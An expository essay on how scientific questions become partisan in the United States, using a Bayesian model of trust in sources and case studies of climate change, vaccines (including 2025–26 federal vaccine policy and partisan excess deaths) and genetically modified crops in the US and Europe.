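Few people can check a climate model themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that differences in whom people believe may be enough to explain the partisan divide over climate change. They distinguished people who want to reach a particular conclusion from people who want to be right but disagree about which evidence is credible. Both kinds may reject the same report. Most studies record only what people conclude, so their results fit either explanation equally well.

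A small calculation shows how people who reason in the same way can move apart. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after a source has reported it:

new probability = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability a person gave the claim before hearing the report, t is the chance that the source would make the report if the claim were true, and f is the chance that it would do so if the claim were false.

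Suppose a government agency reports that a pesticide causes cancer. Before the report, Anna and Ben both thought there was a 50% chance that the pesticide did. Anna trusts the agency. She thinks it would issue this report 90% of the time if the pesticide caused cancer and 10% if it didn't. Ben thinks the agency is careless and likes to regulate, so he puts those chances at 60% and 50%.

- Anna: 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%
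- Ben: 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 55%

They agreed before they read the report and are now 35 points apart, although neither was trying to please a group. Both moved towards the agency's conclusion, Ben only slightly. For Ben to move the other way, he would have to think the agency is more likely to warn about a safe pesticide than a dangerous one. If he thought it issued warnings about 60% of safe pesticides and 40% of dangerous ones, his belief that this one is dangerous would fall to 40%. That is an extreme view of a government agency, though some people may hold it.

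If ten agencies reported the same danger, and Ben thought each was as unreliable as the first but independent of the others, he would be 86% sure of it. Anna would be almost certain, so the gap between them would shrink to about 14 points. Yet thousands of studies support human-caused warming, and many Republicans still doubt it. The trusted-source account can explain this only if doubters think the studies share a fault, such as dependence on the same funders, so that a thousand studies sway them little more than one would.

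People also revise their opinion of a source when they hear what it reports. Suppose two people think an unfamiliar expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (no better than a coin toss). If the expert reports a danger, the person who already thought the danger 90% likely should now see a 62% chance that the expert is good, while the person who thought it only 10% likely should see a 26% chance.

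At the National Research Council workshop, Kahan described an experiment in which he and his colleagues showed people profiles of scientists who took either a high-risk or a low-risk position on subjects such as climate change. Participants tended to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position matched their cultural outlook and to dismiss the scientist when it did not. Kahan took this as a sign that people are motivated to see science as agreeing with their group. But the result does not prove that group loyalty caused it, because anyone with a firm opinion has some reason to doubt a stranger who contradicts it.

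Research on party labels is just as ambiguous. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes an experiment that presented arguments for and against drilling for oil. Republicans judged an argument weak when the researchers attributed it to Democrats and stronger when they attributed it to Republicans. Democrats likewise favoured arguments attributed to their own party. Party loyalty could produce this pattern, but so could an honest belief that the other party's arguments are usually bad.

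Some evidence favours the trusted-source account. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which participants read a scientific claim and learned that someone disagreed with it. Only participants with more scientific knowledge believed the claim less when the critic was an expert in the field or had nothing to gain. If knowledgeable people pay more attention to who is speaking, and Democrats and Republicans trust different speakers, knowledge could widen a political divide without making anyone more biased.

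People also act on their distrust when doing so could seriously harm them. Bayes and colleagues cite a study of smartphone locations in Florida during a hurricane in 2017, which found that residents of Republican-leaning areas were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely than those in Democratic-leaning areas to follow an evacuation advisory. Researchers found no such gap for earlier hurricanes. Kahan assumes that a wrong belief does the believer almost no harm. That may be true of an opinion about the global climate, but staying in the path of a hurricane is dangerous. Many of the people who stayed in Republican-leaning areas probably doubted the warning, although the areas may have differed in other ways too.

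The experiments with tables of numbers fit the account less well. Trust in a source should not affect whether a person can compare two fractions, yet Stagnaro and colleagues found that people compared them better when the answer suited their politics. The account also does not explain why trust divides by party. Party cues are one likely reason. A voter who hears trusted politicians call climate scientists dishonest has reason to discount what those scientists report, and may be reasoning sensibly from bad information.

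### What would narrow a gap

All three explanations imply that better-written summaries of the evidence will do little by themselves. Bayes and colleagues report a survey in which about 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves, so at least half of those who knew the scientists' view did not share it. They also conclude that backlash against evidence is uncommon, and that people who dislike a message more often just dismiss it. In the experiment in *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of climate change after seeing evidence, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology.

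If people adopt their party's view to protect their place in the group, messengers from their own party should help change their minds. A Republican who hears respected Republicans accept human-caused warming can accept it too without seeming disloyal. Kahan and colleagues recommended using communicators from varied cultural backgrounds for this reason. Such messengers should also help if the trusted-source account is right, because Republicans would think them more reliable. Their success therefore would not show which explanation is right. A trusted scientist with no party ties would be a better test. If such a scientist convinces people whose friends all disagree, perceived reliability probably mattered more than group approval.

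Experiments with messengers have had mixed results. Tesler's experiment suggested that agreement among Republican politicians would reduce doubt. But Bayes and colleagues describe a study that gave Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, from either a Republican or a Democratic former member of Congress. None increased support, and three reduced it. The study asked about policy rather than the cause of warming, and one retired politician is a weak signal when the party's current leaders say the opposite.

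Another idea is to let people on both sides compare their answers. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola reported in 2018 that liberals and conservatives interpreted a NASA climate chart more accurately after seeing one another's estimates, but less so when party logos were on the screen. A 2024 attempt to repeat the study failed, according to the entry *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* in FORRT's online record of replications.

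Solution aversion predicts that changing the remedy will change belief in the problem, even if the messenger and the evidence stay the same. Campbell and Kay's result with green technology supports this most directly. But a remedy that reassures one party may make the other doubt the problem, as looser gun laws did with supporters of gun control. To avoid this, communicators would have to present several remedies, or describe the problem before anyone has proposed a remedy.

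How institutions behave matters more under the trusted-source account. People who doubt an agency need a reason to think it would have reported the opposite if the evidence had pointed that way. Ben, for example, might watch the agency clear several pesticides it could easily have condemned. If that lowered his estimate of its false-alarm rate from 50% to 20%, the same cancer report would raise his belief to 75% instead of 55%.

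## How vaccines came to divide the parties

In 2009, 71% of both Democrats and Republicans told Pew Research Center that parents should have to vaccinate their children. By 2014, 76% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said so. In 2019, 86% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans told Pew that public schools should require the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Many Republicans object to compulsion in general, so these small gaps are weak evidence that the parties disagreed about vaccine safety.

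Kahan asked about risk directly in a survey of about 2,300 adults, published in 2014 as *Vaccine Risk Perceptions and Ad Hoc Risk Communication*. Large majorities on the left and the right thought the benefits of childhood vaccines outweighed the risks. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, but the difference was tiny compared with their difference over climate change.

Both liberals and conservatives refused vaccines, though journalists at the time often described refusal as a left-wing habit. Parents in wealthy, liberal places such as Marin County, near San Francisco, were refusing vaccines in unusual numbers. In 2005 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary but then a Democrat and an environmental lawyer, wrote an article linking a mercury-based preservative in vaccines to autism. In the 2018–19 school year, Idaho, which votes heavily Republican, and Oregon, which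 votes Democratic, had the highest exemption rates in the country. In those states, 7% to 8% of kindergarten pupils were exempt from at least one vaccine.

Kahan suspected that careless talk about vaccine refusers could itself divide people. In an experiment within the same survey, some participants read an article that grouped vaccine refusers with people who reject evolution and climate change. These participants' views of vaccine risk then split along cultural lines more than those of participants who had not read it.

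Flu was a partial exception to the early agreement. *Comorbidities, sociodemographic factors, and determinants of health on COVID-19 fatalities* cites research that found Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get a flu vaccine during earlier pandemics. The 2009 swine flu pandemic came in Obama's first year as president, so some Republicans may have distrusted the government promoting the vaccine more than the vaccine itself.

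### Hepatitis B and HPV

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. Kahan compared their vaccines in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) and argued that how a vaccine reaches the public can determine whether people fight over it.

The CDC's advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. Over the next decade most states required it for school, usually on the advice of health officials and with little publicity. Most parents heard about it from their child's doctor, if they heard about it at all. By 2011 more than 90% of American teenagers had received it.

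Regulators approved the first HPV vaccine, Merck's Gardasil, in June 2006, for girls and young women only. Merck expected a competitor before long and lobbied state governments to require the vaccine for schoolgirls. In 2007 at least 24 states considered bills to do so. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, bypassed the legislature and ordered the requirement. Reporters soon pointed out that his former chief of staff was a Merck lobbyist. Texas legislators overturned the order, and Merck stopped lobbying for mandates. By then many parents had first heard of the vaccine through an argument about teenage sex, parents' rights and drug company profits. In 2011 only about 35% of teenage girls had received all three doses.

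A 2010 experiment by Kahan and colleagues suggests how such an argument could divide people. They showed about 1,500 adults a case for requiring the HPV vaccine and a case against it, each attributed to an invented expert. Participants disagreed more when each expert seemed to share the values of the people inclined to agree with that side, and less when the experts took positions participants did not expect.

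The comparison is more persuasive about the role of publicity than about the role of party. Perry was a Republican, as were many of the legislators who overruled him. In the 2011 presidential debates, another Republican, Michele Bachmann, attacked him over the issue. Kahan's experiment also grouped people by cultural outlook rather than party.

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines differ in other ways that could explain much of the contrast. Babies can catch hepatitis B from their mothers at birth, so a doctor can recommend the vaccine without mentioning sex. Doctors give the HPV vaccine at 11 or 12, when parents are more likely to think about what it is for. In 2011 about 53% of teenage girls had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine, and roughly a third of those girls had not finished the course. Politics is a poor explanation for the unfinished courses, because the girls' parents had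 already agreed to the vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine also had its own scares, but they did not make it a party issue in the United States. France suspended vaccination in schools in 1998 over a feared link with multiple sclerosis, and a US House subcommittee held a hearing on the vaccine's safety in 1999.

HPV's bad start did not last either. By 2023 more than three-quarters of American teenagers, boys included, had received at least one dose.

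### COVID-19

Republicans and Democrats were already behaving differently before there was a COVID-19 vaccine. In early 2020 President Trump compared the virus to ordinary flu, while Democratic leaders mostly urged caution. *The health costs of losing political representation* summarises a study of 15 million smartphones, which showed that people in Republican counties kept less distance from one another and that these counties later had more infections and deaths. In another study it cites, party was the best predictor of whether people wore masks.

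The parties sent mixed signals about the vaccine itself. Trump's government paid for much of its development, and he wanted the credit. In September 2020 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take Trump's word that a vaccine was safe. Pew found that the share of Democrats who would get a vaccine fell from 79% in May to 58% in September, while the Republican share fell from 65% to 44%. Both shares fell 21 points, so the gap stayed at 14. By February 2021, with Joe Biden as president, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received a dose or planned to, and the gap had almost doubled to 27 points.

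Vaccine mandates came too late to have started the Republican reaction, though they are a popular explanation for it. Biden announced in September 2021 that large employers would have to require workers to get vaccinated or tested weekly. In KFF's poll that month, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, banned employers from imposing mandates in October, and the Supreme Court blocked Biden's rule for large employers in January 2022.

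The mandates may have done more damage to support for older vaccines. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of Republicans who wanted public schools to require the MMR vaccine fell from 79% to 57%, according to Pew, while the Democratic share went from 86% to 85%. Republicans who came to resent one requirement might well have turned against others, although the poll cannot show that this caused the drop.

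Republican leaders could probably have narrowed the gap by speaking up for the vaccine. In 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement by either Republican or Democratic politicians. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported 7% higher intentions to get vaccinated than those who saw the Democratic one. In about 1,000 counties, Bradley Larsen and colleagues paid for YouTube advertisements that showed Trump recommending the vaccine, and estimated that roughly 104,000 more people got vaccinated as a result. That is a good result for a small campaign, but tens of millions of adults remained unvaccinated. Supporters may also stop following their leaders on an issue. When Trump told a rally in Alabama in August 2021 to take the vaccine, some of the crowd booed.

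### Deaths among registered voters

Counties that vote Republican had higher COVID-19 death rates, but they also tend to be more rural and differ in education and ethnic mix. County figures also cannot show whether the people who died were Republicans. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) avoided part of this problem by using data on individuals. It matched death records from 2018 to 2021 with the 2017 voter files of Florida and Ohio to find the party, age and county of 538,159 people who had died at 25 or older.

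The researchers used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, age group and county would have died each week without a pandemic, and counted deaths above that number as excess deaths. They then compared excess deaths among Republicans and Democrats of similar age in the same state during the same weeks.

| Period | Excess deaths, Democrats | Excess deaths, Republicans | Gap after adjusting for age and state (points) |
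|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 18.8% | 19.4% | −0.9 |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could get one | 18.1% | 25.8% | 7.7 |

In the months after vaccines became available to every adult, about 1,181 Democrats and 1,258 Republicans died for every 1,000 in each party who would have died in a normal period. The Republican excess was 43% higher than the Democratic one, with a margin of error on the adjusted gap of less than two percentage points either way. The gap was largest in counties where few people had been vaccinated and very small where most had.

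The timing suggests that differences in vaccination explain the gap, because most other differences between Republicans and Democrats existed before April 2021 too. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, so Republicans may have entered the pandemic in worse health. That alone would not explain why the gap opened only after vaccines arrived, unless poor health mattered more with later variants, which Wallace and colleagues could not rule out.

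Nearly all of the study's gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats came from Ohio. Over the whole pandemic, Florida's Republicans did not have a significantly higher excess death rate than its Democrats. Ohio voters do not register with a party, so the researchers counted people as Republicans or Democrats if they had recently voted in that party's primary. Primary voters are probably more committed to their party than Florida's registered members, which might explain some of the difference between the states. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The records covered about 83.5% of US deaths and did not include cause of death or vaccination status.

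The estimate also changed before publication. The same researchers' working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines at 10.4 percentage points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. The published gap was only about a quarter smaller in points, but it fell to 43% of the Democratic rate, mainly because the estimate of excess deaths among Democrats rose from about 7% to 18%.

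Party could also have affected deaths through mask rules. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, when few people had been able to get a vaccine, death rates in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules were up to three times those in Democratic-leaning counties. The study measured mask rules set by state governors. Wallace and colleagues compared voters within the same state, so their method would miss harm that a governor's policy did equally to both parties' voters.

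### How far the division has spread

KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults in January 2026 how confident they were that particular vaccines are safe for children.

| Vaccine | Democrats confident | Republicans confident | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 79% | 28% | 51 |
| Flu | About 80% | 52% | About 30 |
| Hepatitis B | 85% | 61% | 24 |

The margin of error is six points for each party and between eight and nine for the gap between them, so all three differences are real. But at least eight in ten people in each party were confident in the MMR and polio vaccines. Among supporters of Make America Healthy Again, the movement associated with Kennedy, the figures were 77% and 78%. A poll that spring by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found that 96% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans called routine childhood vaccines safe.

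COVID-19 vaccines therefore divide the parties about as strongly as climate change does, while the oldest childhood vaccines barely divide them. The COVID-19 vaccine is the only one in the table without the support of most Republicans. The parties are further apart on how much childhood vaccination matters than on whether routine vaccines are safe. These views can differ because a parent can think a vaccine is safe and still doubt that a child needs it. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 63% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party, said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. The Republican figure had been 52% in 2019.

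The party gap on hepatitis B is surprising because Kahan had used that vaccine as an example of one that escaped politics. KFF points out that the hepatitis B and flu vaccines had both just lost their routine recommendation, and Republicans may have taken that as a cue from an administration they support. This cannot fully explain the gap on flu, because parents were already divided by party over flu vaccine safety in the summer of 2025. KFF's January results give no earlier party figures for hepatitis B, so they don't show how much of that gap was new.

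Some of the change may be partisan sorting. Kennedy ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023, then ran as an independent, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. Some of his admirers who doubted vaccines may have followed him.

### Federal policy since 2025

At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy promised senators that he would leave the CDC's vaccine committee (ACIP) alone. He became health secretary in February 2025 and dismissed all 17 members that June. He wrote that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and was "little more than a rubber stamp", and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. Two months later, researchers who had examined members' disclosures reported in *JAMA* that the share with a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The members Kennedy appointed included people who had cast doubt on vaccine safety, according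 to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

State governments soon began to divide by party too. On 3 September 2025, the Democratic governors of California, Oregon and Washington announced that their states would jointly issue vaccine advice. The same day, officials in Republican-led Florida said they would try to end all school vaccine requirements.

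The new committee met later that month, voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December it stopped recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, and left the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the committee had relied on one study and ignored dozens of others.

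On 5 January 2026 the CDC began recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for every child, down from 17. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) lists the six diseases removed: COVID-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and respiratory syncytial virus. Children at high risk would still get these vaccines routinely, and parents of other children could choose them after talking to a doctor.

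Kennedy predicted that the shorter list would "rebuild trust in public health". He and Trump argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most of those countries reach high vaccination rates by persuasion instead of school mandates. KFF found that 14% of adults who had heard about the change trusted the health agencies more because of it, and 53% trusted them less.

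KFF also described the new schedule as making the United States an outlier among its peers. This description and the government's argument can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because officials built their list around vaccines that every comparable country recommends. If even one country decided against a vaccine, that vaccine was left out of the group. A list made this way tends to be shorter than most of the lists it came from. Critics added that a country's choices depend on how common a disease is there and how easily people can see a doctor.

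The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March Brian Murphy, a federal judge appointed by Biden, blocked the new schedule, set aside the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Federal law requires such committees to be balanced, and Murphy concluded that Kennedy had chosen people who were "distinctly unqualified". He also ruled that the CDC could not change the schedule without consulting the committee.

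The administration kept trying. In May Trump signed an order asking the CDC and its advisers to review the shorter list. In June Kennedy's department gave the committee a new charter that put less weight on recommending vaccines and more on other ways to prevent disease. A department spokeswoman said the charter would make the committee more transparent, accountable and efficient. Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the paediatricians, called it an attempt "to make things look better on paper".

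Trump went further on 10 August with an order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). He endorsed a list much like the one Murphy had blocked, called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once manufacturers could supply them, and told federal lawyers to support legal challenges to some state vaccine requirements. He presented these steps as a matter of parental choice and religious freedom. The HPV vaccine was still recommended for every child but the hepatitis B vaccine was not, so a Republican president now gave more support to the vaccine that caused the political fight in 2007 than to the one adopted quietly in 1991.

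Trump cited autism when he signed the order, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, including a Danish one that followed more than 650,000 children and compared those who had the MMR vaccine with those who hadn't. Andrew Racine, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that there was no new evidence for big changes to the schedule and that measles cases were at a 35-year high. The order has little direct legal force. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who studies vaccine policy, told Mosbergen that the CDC would probably face another lawsuit if it acted on the order without following the usual process.

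But the order was a far clearer party cue than anything Republican voters had heard from Trump about vaccines during the pandemic. Kennedy reinforced it on 17 September, when he told a conference of the anti-vaccine group he once chaired that it had a friend in Trump's White House (PBS News, *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded*, 2026).

By then the CDC had almost stopped making vaccine recommendations, as Stobbe (2026) reported on 25 September in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*. The two sides blame each other. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, covered an appeal hearing on 6 October, where a government lawyer said the committee could not meet because Murphy might block any new members too. The medical groups' lawyer said the ban on the 13 appointees protected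 public health. The chief appeals judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to bar them. The government did not appeal against the rest of the ruling, so the July 2025 schedule remained in force.

IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes some of the consequences. The infectious disease society that published it on 10 November is one of the groups suing. Rochelle Walensky, who ran the CDC under Biden, said that nobody had been able to decide whether babies should get an extra, early measles dose during the current outbreak, or to update the advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but they have no power to decide which vaccines the federal programme for poorer children will cover. Kennedy's department is taking nominations for new committee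 members until 31 December.

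## How genetically modified crops stayed outside US party lines

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Within twenty years GM varieties covered more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton fields. Most carry bacterial genes that let the plant survive a weedkiller or make its own insecticide. GM crops stayed outside party lines, although a conflict seemed likely because large companies sold the seeds, environmental groups such as Greenpeace campaigned against them, and the best-known American opponents were on the left. There was also a scientific consensus that one party could have rejected. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed about 900 studies and found no evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than other food.

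Party hardly predicts what Americans believe about GM food. In Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), a survey of 1,480 adults, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said GM food was worse for health than other food. By a rough calculation, a survey of that size could miss a true gap of five or six points, but not one as large as the gap on climate change. NCSE's *When Is A War on Science Partisan?* also reports little difference in a 2006 national survey, in which about a third of liberals and a third of conservatives said they would refuse to eat GM food. Drummond and Fischhoff, who used the same survey, found that more education did not create a divide either.

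Newer figures by party are scarce. The share of all adults who called GM food worse for health rose to 49% in Pew's 2018 survey. Ariel Hasell and Natalie Stroud, who study political communication, reported in 2020 that ideology did not predict whether Americans thought GM food was safe.

### How firm the opinions are

Kahan has warned against reading much into any of these polls, because he thinks most Americans have no settled opinion about GM food and make one up when a pollster asks. There is good evidence for this. In a 2013 survey by Rutgers University, a quarter of adults had never heard of GM food. Only 7% mentioned genetic modification when asked what information was missing from food labels, but 73% wanted a compulsory GM label when the researchers suggested one. In 2015 Oklahoma State University found that 80% of Americans also supported compulsory labels on food containing DNA,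 which is nearly all the food in a supermarket. When Pew offered "don't know enough" as an answer in a survey that ended in early 2020, a third of Americans chose it.

Pew's figures suggest that the lack of a partisan gap wasn't only due to people in both parties guessing. About 16% of adults said they cared a great deal about GM food, and three-quarters of this group thought it was worse for health. These people had an opinion, and they made up the same share of each party.

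Other evidence does point to more concern on the left. The journalist Chris Mooney reviewed the polls in 2013 and thought resistance might be strongest on the far left, though he found plenty of worry across the political spectrum. In Pew's 2016 survey, 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans thought organic produce was healthier. When Californians voted in 2012 on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food, San Francisco and the coast to its north voted yes, while most of the more Republican Central Valley voted no. But people can want a label without believing the food is dangerous, and the Central Valley may have voted no partly because it grows much of the state's food. Democrats may be slightly more worried than Republicans, but no poll has shown a divide close to the one over climate change.

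### Why the parties did not divide

The parties never gave American voters a clear signal about GM food. The California Democratic Party endorsed Proposition 37 and the state's Republicans opposed it, so the issue could have become partisan there. The measure narrowly lost after food and seed companies outspent its supporters by about five to one. Congress then took up labeling, and the parties did not take opposing sides. Pat Roberts, a Republican from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat from Michigan, wrote a bill that required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them use a scannable code instead of words. It also overrode a stricter Vermont law. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it in July 2016. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other liberals objected, which put them at odds with a Democratic president.

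Voters did not divide over GM crops because they lacked cues from politicians, who probably kept quiet largely because of farming. Both parties had senators from states that grew maize and soybeans, and Obama's agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, was a former governor of Iowa who supported biotechnology. Carbon-intensive industry, by contrast, is concentrated in Republican areas. Democrats have since lost Senate seats in Missouri, Indiana and North Dakota, so fewer of them now have a reason to defend GM crops.

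Low public attention also helped keep GM crops out of party politics. Americans mostly buy GM maize and soya as oil, syrup or meat from animals fed on them, and for twenty years these products carried no GM label. However, the public paid little attention partly because politicians said little about the crops, so it is hard to count this as a separate cause. Climate change was also obscure to most voters until politicians began to fight over it.

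GM food may also have stayed outside party lines because people on the left and right share the same worry about it. NCSE traces that worry to an intuition that moving genes between species is unnatural. In the 2006 survey, 38% of people who prayed daily would refuse GM food, compared with 18% of those who prayed less. Hasell and Stroud found no such link with religion, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that concern differs little between parties. The Cultural Cognition Project suggests a simpler explanation, which is that some people are more fearful in general. People who were unusually afraid of carjacking, lift crashes and children drowning in swimming pools were also somewhat more afraid of GM food, while their politics made no difference. In Pew's survey, 79% of the people most concerned about GM food had little or no trust in what food industry leaders said about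 it.

The intuition that genetically modified crops are unnatural cannot explain why the United States avoided a political fight over them, since Europeans shared it and fought for decades. The proposed remedies were labels and bans, so solution aversion predicts that conservatives, who tend to dislike regulating business, would play down the danger, but they did not. One possible reason is that worried shoppers could avoid the crops without any law, whereas no one can avoid climate change by shopping differently. In Pew's survey, 74% of those who cared a great deal about the issue had bought food labelled GMO-free.

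Parts of the campaign against GM food also fit the definition of organised doubt, since organic food companies paid for some of the work disputing the food's safety. As with tobacco, this was not enough to divide the parties. The best-supported explanation is that politicians never took opposite sides, largely because farmers mattered to both parties, though a single case cannot show how much each cause contributed. The parties could still divide over GM food. Before he became health secretary, Kennedy helped to sue Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, over its weedkiller. If he and Trump campaigned against GM food together, Republican voters would have their first clear cue to oppose it.

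### Europe's controversy

GM food came to Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. The first shipments of American GM soya arrived later that year.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He had not yet published the work. His institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded in 1999 that he had tested too few rats and that their diets differed in other ways, so the results showed nothing about GM food. *The Lancet* published part of the research anyway. Campaigners took his treatment as evidence that scientists were hiding something.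 British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999.

European governments approved no new GM product between October 1998 and May 2004. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced in June 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Green parties were then in government in France, Germany and Italy. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay but did not judge whether the crops were safe.

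The next scare came in September 2012, when the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats with large tumours. His team had fed 200 rats for two years on combinations of the GM maize NK603, the weedkiller Roundup and ordinary feed. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age, so chance could easily produce differences between groups. Journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to promise not to show it to other scientists. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. Another journal republished the paper in 2014. Later feeding studies paid for by the EU and the French government found no sign of harm.

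Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban a GM crop from their fields without showing that it is dangerous. Seventeen countries and parts of two others used this opt-out within months. Greens and campaign groups led the opposition, but it also included conservatives in Austria and Bavaria and Hungary's nationalist government, which put a commitment to GM-free farming into the country's constitution in 2011. In many European countries, the parties came closer to jointly rejecting GM crops than to fighting over them.

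### What happened to research

Field trials test whether a plant that works in a greenhouse also works on a farm. Notifications of planned GM trials in the EU fell from about 250 in 1998 to about 60 in 2001. They recovered to roughly a hundred a year in the late 2000s, then dropped to around ten a year by the mid-2010s. American regulators authorised 1,194 field releases in 2002.

Opponents of GM crops destroyed some of the trials that went ahead. The French biologist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 attacks on trials run by European universities and public institutes. In August 2010 about 60 activists pulled up 70 GM vines at Colmar in eastern France, where a public institute was testing resistance to a virus. They did so even though the institute had planned the trial with a local committee that included critics of GM crops.

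In 2012 protesters threatened a trial of GM wheat at Rothamsted, a research institute north of London. The research cost £732,000, and fences and guards cost about £2.2 million. Because the trial survived, the researchers could report that the wheat did not repel aphids in the field as it was supposed to.

BASF, the German chemical company, announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, cut about 140 jobs in Europe and stop developing GM crops intended solely for European farmers. It said most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. Two years earlier, BASF had won approval for a GM potato after waiting more than a decade, but few farmers planted it.

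Regulation and hostility both raised the cost of research, and Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tried to separate the two costs in a 2011 study of field trials in Switzerland. For every euro spent on the research itself, the trials needed 78 cents for security, 31 cents for biosafety measures and 17 cents for government supervision. Hostility thus added 78 cents and regulation 48. But the calculation covers only one set of trials that went ahead, and leaves out every project that researchers abandoned because they expected to be refused permission or thought nobody would buy the product.

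In a 2003 survey for the European Commission's research centre, 39% of the organisations that replied, including 61% of the private companies, had cancelled GM research in the previous four years. They most often blamed unclear law and uncertain markets, and the market uncertainty came largely from hostility among shoppers and supermarkets. Spain had the same EU rules as France and Germany but much less opposition. Its farmers kept planting GM maize, and it hosted a large share of the EU's remaining trials. EU law alone therefore did not stop research, although the effects of law and public hostility are hard to separate completely because governments wrote strict rules in response to that hostility.

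Public worry about GM organisms made research into their safety easier to justify, and the EU spent more than €300 million on it over about 25 years. At the same time, scientists who wanted to develop new crops found it harder to test them.

American researchers had lighter rules and no party conflict, but some still faced hostility. On the last day of 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front set fire to offices at Michigan State University over its work on GM crops, causing about $1 million of damage. Starting in 2015, US Right to Know, a campaign group funded largely by an organic consumers' association, used public records laws to request the emails of more than 40 academics, mostly at state universities. Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, had said he had no financial ties to Monsanto, but his emails showed that the company had given his university $25,000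 for his public talks on biotechnology. Folta received threats, and the university redirected the money.

The requests exposed a connection that the public had a fair interest in knowing about. They also took up researchers' time and showed others what might happen if they spoke in public, whether or not they had anything to hide. There is no good estimate of how many scientists avoided the subject as a result. NCSE argues that the long fight drove out nearly everyone except companies seeking a profit. Regulation also added to the cost of bringing a new GM trait to market, which few universities could afford. An industry survey in 2011 put that cost at $136 million, about a quarter of it for meeting regulators' requirements.

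### The 2026 EU regulation

Gene editing lets scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same law as older GM crops. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and after three years of debate the EU adopted a regulation on what it calls new genomic techniques.

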